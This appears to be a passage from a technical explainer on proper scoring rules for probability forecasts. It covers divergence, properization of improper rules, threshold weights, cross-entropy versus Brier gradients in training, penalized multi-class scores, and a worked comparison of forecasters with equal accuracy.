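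A proper rule needs more than a concave honest expected loss. Its losses must also come from lines that touch the curve of that expected loss without crossing it. Brehmer and Gneiting use absolute error to show that concavity is not enough. An honest forecaster's expected absolute error is 2q(1 − q), which is concave and exactly twice the Brier curve, but the lines for absolute error have only half the required slope. For example, the line for a report of 0.6 passes below the curve when q is between 0.5 and 0.6. A forecaster who believes 55% therefore does better by reporting 60%, with an expected loss of 0.490 instead of 0.495.

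### Divergence, or the price of a wrong probability

The vertical gap between the ruler and the curve at q is the expected cost of reporting p when the truth is q:

d(p, q) = L(p, q) − H(q).

This is the rule's divergence. It separates the part of the expected loss that a better forecaster could have avoided from H(q), which nobody could avoid without more information. For cross-entropy it equals

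q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the Brier score it is (p − q)². For zero-one loss it is 0 when p and q produce the same label and |2q − 1| when they don't.

| Rule | H(q) | H at q = 0.6 | Divergence, report 0.9 | Divergence, report 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
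| Cross-entropy | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | 0.673 | 0.311 | 0.081 |
| Brier score | q(1 − q) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Zero-one, t = 0.5 | min(q, 1 − q) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

When the true probability is 60%, cross-entropy and the Brier score both give a forecast of 90% a worse expected score than a forecast of 40%. Zero-one loss reverses the order, because only the 90% forecast predicts the more likely label.

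Divergence resembles a distance but usually isn't symmetric. Under cross-entropy, the divergence is 0.311 when the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6, but 0.226 when the two are swapped. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that for yes-or-no events a symmetric divergence must be a multiple of (p − q)². The Brier score is therefore the only proper scoring rule, apart from changes of scale, that always penalizes overstatement and understatement of the same size equally. Some familiar measures of the difference between distributions are not the divergence of any proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel give the Hellinger and total variation distances as examples, and note that in the large family that includes both, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from a proper scoring rule.

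### Turning any decision into a proper scoring rule

*The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) builds scoring rules from decision problems instead of curves. A decision problem consists of the possible outcomes, the available acts and a loss for each pair of act and outcome. The forecast determines which act is chosen, namely the one that would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were true. The forecast's score is the loss from that act under the outcome that occurs.

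Suppose a road crew must decide in the evening how much salt to spread. The losses, in thousands of dollars, are as follows:

| Act | Ice | No ice | Best when the probability of ice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No salt | 10 | 0 | below 20% |
| Light salting | 6 | 1 | 20% to 60% |
| Heavy salting | 4 | 4 | above 60% |

The last column comes from comparing expected losses. If the probability of ice is q, these are 10q, 1 + 5q and 4, so the first two are equal at q = 0.2 and the last two at q = 0.6. A forecast of 30% falls between these values and leads to light salting, so its score is 6 if ice forms and 1 if it doesn't.

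A score built in this way is always proper. If the true probability is q, reporting q leads to the act with the lowest expected loss under q, and any other report leads to an act that is no better. This holds for any number of acts and any losses. If the losses are foolish, the score is still proper, but it rewards forecasts that are good for making foolish decisions.

Dawid shows that, if every forecast has exactly one best act, the score is strictly proper if and only if different forecasts always lead to different acts. The road crew's score fails this condition because forecasts of 30% and 50% both lead to light salting. Zero-one loss also fails it, because the only acts are the labels "yes" and "no" and every forecast above 0.5 leads to "yes".

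A decision with a finite number of acts cannot give a strictly proper score. Each act's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against q, and H is the lowest of these lines at each q. The road crew's H rises with slope 10 up to q = 0.2, then with slope 5 up to q = 0.6, and is flat after that. More acts would add more corners, but H would still be straight between them.

A strictly proper score therefore needs a continuous range of acts. If the act is to choose a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome, the best choice under a forecast p is p itself, and the score is the Brier score. Cross-entropy can come from a bet in which a gambler divides a sum of money between "yes" and "no", keeps a fixed multiple of whatever was on the winning side, and values money by its logarithm. The gambler does best to put a share p on "yes" and 1 − p on "no", and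 the loss is minus the logarithm of the winning share, plus a constant.

Constants of this kind don't matter. Dawid calls two decision problems equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying all the losses by a positive number and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. If ice caused another $5,000 of damage that salt couldn't prevent, every act would cost $5,000 more on icy nights. The crew's best acts and the differences between forecasts would stay the same. On the graph, this would add a sloping straight line to H and leave all its bends unchanged.

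Dawid's construction also yields every proper scoring rule. Given a proper rule, let the acts be the possible reports and the losses be the ones the rule assigns. Reporting p is then the best act under p, so the construction returns the original rule.

### Repairing improper rules

If the acts are reports and the losses come from an improper rule, the construction turns that rule into a proper one. Brehmer and Gneiting call this special case "properization". The new rule gives each forecast p the loss that the original rule gives to p*, the report that would have the lowest expected loss if p were true. The forecaster then has no reason to misreport their belief, because the new rule already replaces it with the report that minimizes their expected loss under the original rule.

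Absolute error becomes zero-one loss, which no longer distinguishes 51% from 99%. Cubed error, |p − y|³, comes out better. Its expected value under a belief q is q(1 − p)³ + (1 − q)p³, and setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = √[q/(1 − q)].

A forecaster who believes 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, should therefore report odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Absolute error encourages exaggeration, whereas cubed error encourages excessive caution because it penalizes large errors so heavily. But different beliefs still lead to different best reports, so the repaired rule is strictly proper. It scores a forecast of 90% as if it were 75%, which gives (1 − 0.75)³ = 0.016 if the event happens and 0.75³ = 0.42 if it doesn't. Brehmer and Gneiting do the corresponding calculation for forecasts of numerical quantities, using any power of the error. They find that powers above 1 give strictly proper rules,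 under some conditions on the forecasts, while for powers of 1 or less the forecaster does best by claiming complete certainty.

Properization fails when no best report exists. In one of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples, a forecaster states a mean and a variance for some quantity, and the loss is the squared error divided by the stated variance. Stating a larger variance always lowers the expected loss, so without an upper limit on the variance there is no p* to use.

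### Every binary proper rule adds up threshold losses

A third description of proper rules explains most directly what accuracy leaves out. Any proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the cost-weighted losses from the previous section over all thresholds between 0 and 1, apart from technicalities about forecasts exactly at a threshold. The loss at threshold c is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss.

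Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Savage in 1971. They credit the most general version to Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*. If w(c) is the weight on threshold c, and a forecast of certainty that proves right has a loss of zero, then

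S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc,

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc,

with w(c) = −H″(c), where H″ is the second derivative of the entropy curve.

The limits of the integrals follow from how each threshold labels the forecast. A forecast of p becomes a "no" at every threshold c above p, and if the event happens, each of these labels is a miss with a penalty of 1 − c. At thresholds up to p the forecast becomes a "yes", and if the event doesn't happen, each of these labels is a false alarm with a penalty of c.

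The weight w(p) = −H″(p) comes from differentiating S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p). The two H′ terms cancel, leaving −pH″(p), or p w(p). Integrating this derivative from 0 to p gives the second integral. Similarly, the derivative of S(p, 1) is (1 − p)H″(p) = −(1 − p)w(p), and integrating from p to 1 gives the first. The weight can't be negative because H is concave, so its slope never increases.

For the Brier score, H″ is −2, so the weight is 2 at every threshold:

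S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²,

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p².

For cross-entropy, differentiating the slope ln(1 − p) − ln p gives H″(p) = −1/(1 − p) − 1/p = −1/[p(1 − p)]. The weight is therefore 1/[c(1 − c)], and

S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p,

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p).

For zero-one loss, H has slope 1 below p = 0.5 and slope −1 above it, so all the weight is a single point of size 2 at c = 0.5. If the event happens and p is below 0.5, the loss is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. If the event doesn't happen and p is 0.5 or more, the loss is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Otherwise the loss is 0.

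| Rule | Weight | At c = 0.01 | At c = 0.1 | At c = 0.5 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | infinite |
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero-one, t = 0.5 | point weight of 2 | 0 | 0 | all of it | 2 |

The Brier score and zero-one loss have the same total weight, but the Brier score spreads it evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1, while zero-one loss puts it all at 0.5. Cross-entropy puts much more weight near 0 and 1. At a threshold of 1%, its penalty is 100 for a miss and about 1 for a false alarm, compared with 1.98 and 0.02 under the Brier score. Flores and colleagues note that cross-entropy weights thresholds evenly when they are measured in log-odds, ln[c/(1 − c)]. On that scale, the range from odds of 1:100 to 1:10 gets as much weight as the range from 1:10 to 1:1.

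Some rules put even more weight on extreme thresholds than cross-entropy does. Buja and colleagues work out the scoring rule implicit in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers. The rule's loss is √[(1 − p)/p] if the event happens and √[p/(1 − p)] if it doesn't. At a threshold of 0.5 it has the same weight as cross-entropy, but at 1% its weight is about 508, five times as large. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting succeeds despite this loss function.

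The road crew's score also fits the formula. Its H has corners at 0.2 and 0.6, and the slope drops by 5 at each. The score is five times the cost-weighted loss at a threshold of 0.2, plus five times the loss at 0.6, plus, on icy nights, the $4,000 that ice costs even a crew that knows it is coming. If the forecast is 30% and the night is icy, the lower threshold gives a correct "yes", which adds no loss, and the upper one gives a miss, which adds 5 × 0.4 = 2, in thousands of dollars. Adding the 4 for the ice gives 6, the figure in the table for light salting.

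### Constants and signs in the published versions

The Brier score is twice the average cost-weighted loss when all cost ratios are equally likely. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two in their main text, though the last line of their proof in the appendix indicates that it belongs there. For example, if a forecast gives a probability of 0.7 to an event that happens, the average loss over all thresholds is ∫ (1 − c) dc from 0.7 to 1, which is 0.045, whereas the Brier score is 0.09. The missing factor doesn't affect any ranking by the Brier score alone, but it would matter to someone adding the score to other costs. Flores and colleagues do include the factor in their formula for accuracy, which is one minus twice the cost-weighted loss at a cost ratio of 0.5.

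The signs in the 2005 report by Gneiting and Raftery are inconsistent. They treat scores as rewards, so their entropy function G is convex and the weight should be +G″. But the passage on weights gives −G″, then lists a concave function for the Brier score and a convex one for the logarithmic score. Their Brier score also adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its weight is 4 rather than 2. Buja and colleagues omit a factor of one half from the weight for boosting.

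A reader can compute the weight directly by differentiating the loss for an event that doesn't happen and dividing by p. For the Brier score, this gives 2p/p = 2. For cross-entropy, it gives 1/(1 − p) divided by p, or 1/[p(1 − p)]. A negative result at any p means either a sign error or an improper rule.

Gneiting and Raftery's statement of Schervish's theorem counts a forecast exactly at a threshold as a "no", whereas the formulas here count it as a "yes". This changes the score only if the rule has a point weight at that threshold, as zero-one loss does.

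### One threshold or all of them

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes q but reports p. The two numbers produce different labels only at thresholds between them. At each such threshold c, the report produces the worse label and raises the expected loss by |q − c|. The divergence is therefore the sum of |q − c| w(c) over the thresholds between p and q. With the Brier weight of 2, this is (p − q)², as before.

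A rule is strictly proper exactly when it puts some weight in every interval of thresholds, however short, because then any dishonest report has a worse expected score at some threshold that carries weight. Cross-entropy and the Brier score meet this condition. Accuracy doesn't, since its only weight is at 0.5. The road crew's score has weight at two thresholds, so it penalizes more kinds of dishonest reports than accuracy does but still leaves most of them unpenalized.

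If model A has an average cost-weighted loss no higher than model B's at every threshold on the same cases, then A does at least as well as B under every proper scoring rule, because no threshold has a negative weight. If each model is better at some thresholds, two proper rules can rank them differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen with imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data.

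Accuracy at 0.5 compares forecasters at only one threshold, so it doesn't show which is better at 10% or 90%. If one forecaster gives an event a 51% chance and another gives it 99%, and the event doesn't happen, both have a zero-one loss of 1, but their Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.98. The difference of 0.72 comes from thresholds between 51% and 99%, where only the second forecaster would have raised a false alarm.

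## What cross-entropy charges for right and wrong predictions

A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The same forecast has a cross-entropy of 4.605, and cross-entropy has no maximum. On a single forecast it is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is also the single-case formula in the documentation of scikit-learn's *log_loss*, a function in a Python library for machine learning. One column of figures therefore covers events that happen and events that don't:

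| Probability given to the actual outcome | Label at threshold 0.5 | Cross-entropy | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.7 | right | 0.357 | 0 |
| 0.51 | right | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.49 | wrong | 0.713 | 1 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 1.204 | 1 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 2.303 | 1 |
| 0.01 | wrong | 4.605 | 1 |

When the predicted probability of the true class falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the predicted label becomes wrong and accuracy on that case drops from 1 to 0, but cross-entropy rises by only 0.04. A fall from 0.99 to 0.51 raises cross-entropy by 0.66, more than sixteen times as much, but accuracy stays at 1 because the label is still right.

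Halving the probability of the actual outcome always adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the loss, and dividing it by ten adds 2.303. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the loss as much as lowering it from 10% to 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives forecasters a reason to think hard before reporting such probabilities. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

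*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the events are independent, a forecaster's losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability they assigned to everything that happened. For example, someone who gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to three actual outcomes has losses of 0.105, 0.357 and 0.693. These add up to 1.155, which is −ln 0.315, and 0.315 is the product of the three probabilities. Dividing a loss by 0.693 converts it to bits, the unit of information theory, so a 50% forecast always has a loss of one bit.

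### The gradient, and what it does in training

Many classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy on past cases. Such a model usually computes the log-odds z = ln[p/(1 − p)] and then converts them to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − y)/[p(1 − p)], the formula from the propriety test with the outcome y in place of the belief q. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the gradient with respect to the log-odds:

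(p − y)/[p(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = p − y.

Training moves z a small step against the gradient, raising it in proportion to 1 − p if the event happened and lowering it in proportion to p if it didn't. For an event that happened, a prediction of 0.01 therefore moves z 99 times as far as a prediction of 0.99. The gradient, p − y, always lies between −1 and 1, so one case has a limited effect on z even when its loss is very large.

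For the Brier score the same calculation gives 2(p − y)p(1 − p), which behaves very differently when the model is confident and wrong:

| p, when the event happened | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0002 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.018 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.02 |

Training with the Brier score barely corrects a model that gave a 1% probability to an event that happened. Training with accuracy would be worse, because its gradient is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else.

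Since p − y is never zero for p between 0 and 1, training on any case keeps pushing z towards certainty, even after the predicted label is right. Whether the model becomes certain depends on whether it can tell the cases apart. Suppose it must give the same probability to 100 cases, and the event happens in 60 of them. At p = 0.9, the 60 events contribute 60 × (−0.1) = −6 to the gradient and the other 40 cases contribute 40 × 0.9 = 36, so training lowers p. At p = 0.6, the contributions are −24 and 24, which cancel, so p stays where it is.

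A large neural network can often memorize its training cases, and then no wrong predictions are left to hold its confidence down. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cites a result by Soudry and others that, for data a model can separate perfectly, training can keep raising its confidence after it has stopped making training errors. This can improve probabilities that were too cautious, but in practice the probabilities often get worse. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) found that, by the end of training, classifiers trained with cross-entropy frequently had confidence near 100% on test cases, including cases they got wrong. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) found that calibration and cross-entropy on held-out data were best early in training and then deteriorated, while accuracy peaked when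 confidence was already extreme. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities minimize the expected loss on the cases the model will face, but training only minimizes the loss on the cases it has seen.

With several classes, the gradient of cross-entropy for each class's score is that class's predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the true class. Language models use this gradient to learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked whether cross-entropy's heavy emphasis on unlikely tokens helps when a model that already knows a lot is trained further on worked answers. They compared cross-entropy with the loss 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct token. The gradient of that loss has size p(1 − p), so very unlikely tokens have little effect on training.

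Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with a strong background in mathematics, averaged 22.7 on five mathematics benchmarks after training with cross-entropy and 36.5 after training with the loss 1 − p. Training with cross-entropy but skipping all tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2. The choice of loss hardly mattered on medical reasoning, and cross-entropy was better on puzzles of a kind missing from the models' earlier training. The loss 1 − p is the absolute error, which is improper. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks depend on the answers rather than the probabilities, so these results are evidence about how to get more answers right and no reason to evaluate forecasts by 1 − p.

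### Does cross-entropy punish honest doubt?

A forecaster who says 60% and turns out to be right has a loss of 0.511, while one who says 90% has a loss of 0.105. This can look unfair to the person who admitted some doubt. But the comparison leaves out the occasions on which the event doesn't happen:

| True probability | Report | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
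| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.551 |

When the true probability is 60%, doubt is justified, and reporting 90% instead raises the expected loss from 0.673 to 0.984. Expressing doubt raises the expected loss only when the doubt is unwarranted, as in the last row, where the forecaster reports 60% for an event that is 90% likely. The honest forecaster in the first row has a higher expected loss than the one in the third because the event is harder to predict. Reducing that loss would require better information, not a more confident report.

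Cross-entropy penalizes underconfidence less than overconfidence. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that overstating the probability of the likelier outcome adds more to the expected loss than understating it by the same amount. If the true probability is 80%, reporting 90% adds 0.044 to the expected loss, while reporting 70% adds only 0.026. An overstatement of 8 percentage points adds about as much as an understatement of 10. The difference is larger near certainty. At a true probability of 90%, reporting 99% adds 0.144 and reporting 81% adds 0.031.

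The same tendency usually appears in forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperatures. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that if a quantity follows a bell curve, the logarithmic score favours a forecast with twice the true variance over one with half of it. The formula for the divergence gives an extra expected loss of 0.097 for the wide forecast and 0.153 for the narrow one. They also found exceptions, including Poisson-distributed counts, for which the logarithmic score favours underestimating the rate.

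Buchweitz and colleagues add that a proper score is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecaster knows the true distribution with certainty, which is rare. For a yes-or-no event, this is too pessimistic if "honesty" means reporting one's own belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability q is either 50% or 70%, and finds both equally plausible. The expected loss of any report is linear in q, so averaging over the two possibilities gives the same expected loss as q = 0.6, and 60% is still the best report. The forecaster may be wrong about the 50% and the 70%, and no scoring rule can prevent that.

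### With three classes, a wrong label can beat a right one

With k classes, a forecast is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Cross-entropy is still −ln of the probability given to the true class. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, compare two forecasts for a case in which class 2 is the true one:

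| Forecast | Label | Cross-entropy | Brier score, summed over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.33, 0.34, 0.33] | class 2, right | 1.079 | 0.653 |
| [0.51, 0.49, 0] | class 1, wrong | 0.713 | 0.520 |

The forecast with the wrong label has the better score under both rules. (The journal version of 2025 gives 0.469 as the log loss of the upper forecast, because it uses base-10 logarithms there, as *Minimal Superior Penalties* points out.)

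With k classes, a loss between ln 2 and ln k can come from either a right or a wrong predicted label. If the label is right, the true class has the highest of the k probabilities. They add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/k, and the loss is at most ln k. If the label is wrong, some other class has a probability at least as high as the true class's. Together the two can't exceed 1, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss is at least ln 2.

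For two classes, both limits are 0.693 and there is no overlap, so the table at the start of this section never shows a wrong label with a lower loss than a right one. The overlap runs from 0.693 to 1.099 for three classes and from 0.693 to 2.303 for ten.

The summed Brier score has the same problem. Let t be the probability of the true class. If the predicted label is wrong, another class has probability at least t, so the score is at least (1 − t)² + t², which is never below 1/2. If the predicted label is right, no other probability exceeds t. The squares of the others then add up to at most t(1 − t), so the score is at most (1 − t)² + t(1 − t) = 1 − t, which can't exceed 1 − 1/k. These limits are again equal for two classes, but with three or more the ranges of scores for right and wrong labels overlap.

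### Adding a penalty for wrong labels

Ahmadian and colleagues call a scoring rule "superior" if every forecast with a right label scores better than every forecast with a wrong one. They achieve this by adding a fixed penalty to the loss whenever the label is wrong. The penalty equals the highest possible loss for a forecast with a right label, which is ln k for cross-entropy and (k − 1)/k for the summed Brier score. In the three-class example, the penalty raises the cross-entropy loss for the forecast with the wrong label from 0.713 to 1.812, above the 1.079 for the forecast with the right label.

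Ahmadian later showed in *Minimal Superior Penalties* that a smaller penalty is enough, because a wrong label already costs at least ln 2. The penalty only has to exceed the width of the overlap:

| Classes | Cross-entropy: penalty must exceed ln(k/2) | 2024 penalty, ln k | Brier: penalty must exceed (k − 2)/(2k) | 2024 penalty, (k − 1)/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
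| 10 | 1.609 | 2.303 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 47 | 3.157 | 3.850 | 0.479 | 0.979 |

The penalty is a multiple of the zero-one loss, which is proper. Adding it to a strictly proper rule gives another strictly proper rule, because an honest report minimizes both parts and is the only report that minimizes the strictly proper part. The 2024 paper reached the same conclusion, but its proof wrongly assumed that an honest forecaster never incurs the penalty. Honest forecasters incur it whenever their most probable class isn't the one that occurs.

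The argument also needs a rule for ties. If two or more classes share the highest probability, there are three obvious ways to choose the label, and only one of them keeps the score strictly proper:

- **A fixed order decides**, for example the lowest-numbered class. Exactly one class is then the label, and the score is strictly proper for any size of penalty.
- **Every tied class counts as right.** A forecaster can then avoid the penalty altogether by giving all classes the same probability. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the penalty is ln 3. An honest report has an expected loss of 1.030 plus half the penalty, or 1.579, while a report of one third for each class has a loss of 1.099.
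- **Every tie counts as wrong.** If two classes really are equally likely and ahead of the rest, an honest forecaster always pays the penalty and can do better by moving one of them up very slightly. The score isn't even proper in that case, however small the penalty.

The code released with the 2024 paper counts every tied class as right. This probably had no effect on the results, since a trained network almost never produces an exact tie. Ahmadian notes that ties occur before training starts and when a computer stores probabilities with few digits, and breaking them in a fixed order has no drawback.

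### Do the penalized scores select better models?

During training, developers usually save several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score on held-out data. Ahmadian and colleagues tested their penalized scores on this task with nine sets of sensor and time-series data, on subjects such as human movement, air pollution and power use. They judged the chosen models by macro-F1. In all 36 comparisons, the model selected with the penalized score had a higher macro-F1 than the one selected with the ordinary score, by 0.03 to 8.6 percentage points.

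Half of those comparisons involve the Brier score, and Ahmadian has since reported a problem with them. The released code averaged the squared errors over the classes instead of summing them, but didn't shrink the penalty to match. The algorithm printed in the 2024 preprint does shrink it, so the fault seems to lie in the code. With 13 classes, the code's penalty is equivalent to a penalty of 12 on the summed score, where a prediction with the right label never scores above 0.92. Choosing a model by such a score is almost the same as counting its errors, so a better macro-F1 is to be expected. The comparisons based on cross-entropy don't have this problem, and all 18 of them favoured the penalty.

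Ahmadian's newer experiment varied the size of the penalty. It used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which both have ten classes. Each dataset came in four versions: complete, reduced, with some wrong labels added, and both reduced and mislabelled. Five networks were trained on each version with ordinary cross-entropy, and the penalty affected only which saved version Ahmadian kept. In four of the eight conditions macro-F1 was already above 90% and the penalty made almost no difference. The averages for the other four, with penalties added to cross-entropy, were:

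| Penalty | Macro-F1 | Calibration error | Cross-entropy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.626 | 0.176 | 1.227 |
| 1.609 (the lower limit) | 0.641 | 0.209 | 1.235 |
| 2.303 (the 2024 penalty) | 0.648 | 0.226 | 1.245 |
| 50 (almost the error rate alone) | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its labels and the share of those labels that are correct. As the penalty grows, macro-F1 improves while calibration and cross-entropy get worse.

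The rise in macro-F1 may be due to chance. The planned test compared the 2024 penalty with one just above the lower limit, across all eight conditions. The larger penalty scored 0.0034 higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0011 to 0.0078. The difference looks statistically significant if every network and selection method is treated as a separate observation, but Ahmadian rejects that version of the test because many of those observations come from the same training run. There was no formal test of the larger step from no penalty to the lower limit.

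Ahmadian later added EMNIST Balanced, a dataset of handwritten characters in 47 classes, and the rise didn't appear there. Macro-F1 was 0.8907 with the Brier score alone, 0.8900 with the 2024 penalty added and 0.8898 with much larger penalties, while calibration error grew from 0.014 to 0.019. The number of classes may not explain the difference, because this is one dataset and the networks were trained on all of its data with clean labels.

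Someone who wants a high macro-F1 can more simply select models by macro-F1 itself. Across the five conditions with room for improvement, this gave an average macro-F1 of 0.7006, against 0.6845 when selecting by the Brier score without a penalty. No penalty raised the average above 0.7006.

### Should a right label always score better?

The case for the requirement is strongest when a system acts only on its top label and all mistakes are equally harmful. For example, a package sent to the wrong one of ten depots is equally misplaced no matter how much probability the sorting system gave the correct depot.

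That requirement is a poor one for probability forecasts in general, though. In the three-class example, the forecast [0.51, 0.49, 0] gave the true class 49%, and [0.33, 0.34, 0.33] gave it 34%. If both forecasters are honest and well calibrated, the first has ruled out a class and will be right 51% of the time, with an average cross-entropy of 0.693. The second knows almost nothing and will be right 34% of the time, with an average cross-entropy of 1.099. A doctor choosing between three diagnoses would learn much more from the first forecast, even when the 49% diagnosis turns out to be correct.

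The requirement also conflicts with the principle that a forecaster's score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) quotes the statistician José Bernardo's 1979 argument for this principle, which concerns how to judge a scientist's final conclusions. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020), the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule that satisfies it, except for yes-or-no events, where every rule does because one probability determines the other. The penalty violates the principle because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If a forecaster gives the true class 49%, the penalty is zero when the other two classes have 26% and 25%, but the full 1.099 when one of them has all 51%.

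The requirement also doesn't ensure that a model with more correct labels has a lower average loss. Suppose there are two cases with three classes and the penalty is ln 3. One model gives the true class 0.9 in the first case, so its label is correct, and 0.001 in the second, so its label is wrong. Its average penalized loss is 4.06. Another model gives the true class 0.49 in both cases and gets both labels wrong, but its average penalized loss is only 1.81.

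The average penalized score equals the average cross-entropy plus the penalty times the error rate. Reporting the cross-entropy and the error rate separately gives readers the same information and lets them decide how much a wrong label matters.

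## Forecasters with the same accuracy and different probabilities

Four forecasters predict the same 200 cases, and the event happens in 140 of them. A gives every case a probability of 0.51, B gives 0.70 and C gives 0.99. D gives 0.85 to 100 of the cases, where the event happens in 85, and 0.55 to the other 100, where it happens in 55.

At a threshold of 0.5, each of these forecasts becomes a "yes". All four forecasters therefore have 140 hits, 60 false alarms, no misses and no correct negatives. Their accuracy is 70%, precision 70%, recall 100% and F1 82%, and they also score the same on any other metric computed from those labels.

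### Scoring the four by hand

A, B and C each repeat one number, so each has only two possible losses. A's cross-entropy is −ln 0.51 = 0.6733 when the event happens and −ln 0.49 = 0.7133 when it doesn't. D has four possible losses, two for each half of the cases. The averages are:

A: (140 × 0.6733 + 60 × 0.7133)/200 = 0.685

B: (140 × 0.3567 + 60 × 1.2040)/200 = 0.611

C: (140 × 0.0101 + 60 × 4.6052)/200 = 1.389

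D: (85 × 0.1625 + 15 × 1.8971 + 55 × 0.5978 + 45 × 0.7985)/200 = 0.555

The Brier scores use squared differences instead:

A: (140 × 0.49² + 60 × 0.51²)/200 = 0.246

B: (140 × 0.30² + 60 × 0.70²)/200 = 0.210

C: (140 × 0.01² + 60 × 0.99²)/200 = 0.294

D: (85 × 0.15² + 15 × 0.85² + 55 × 0.45² + 45 × 0.55²)/200 = 0.188

| Forecaster | Accuracy | AUC | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
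| A: always 0.51 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.246 |
| B: always 0.70 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| C: always 0.99 | 70% | 0.5 | 1.389 | 0.294 |
| D: 0.85 or 0.55 | 70% | 0.68 | 0.555 | 0.188 |
| Always 0.5 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

C scores worse under both rules than someone who always says 0.5 and doesn't even know that the event is common. (The last row has 70% accuracy only because a forecast exactly at the threshold counts as a "yes".) Of C's total loss of 277.7, 276.3 comes from the 60 cases in which the event didn't happen.

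Forecasts less extreme than C's 0.99 can also score worse than always saying 0.5. With these outcomes, repeating any probability above about 0.86 gives a worse cross-entropy, and repeating any probability above 0.90 gives a worse Brier score.

### Splitting a score into three parts

B improves on A and C by stating the right overall frequency, while D improves on B by telling cases apart. A single average doesn't distinguish these two kinds of improvement. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score can be split so that it does:

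score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

To compute the parts, put all cases with the same forecast p into one group, and let f be the share of that group in which the event happened. Let r be the share over all cases, known as the base rate, which is 0.7 here. With the generalised entropy H and the divergence d of the scoring rule:

- Uncertainty is H(r), the score of someone who always reports the base rate. It is the same for everyone who forecasts the same cases.
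- Resolution is the average of d(r, f) over all cases. It is large when the groups' event frequencies are far from the base rate.
- Calibration error is the average of d(p, f), the price of reporting p where the event happens with frequency f.

The proof is short. The average loss in a group is L(p, f), which equals H(f) + d(p, f) by the definition of divergence. Averaging over the groups gives

score = average of H(f) + calibration error.

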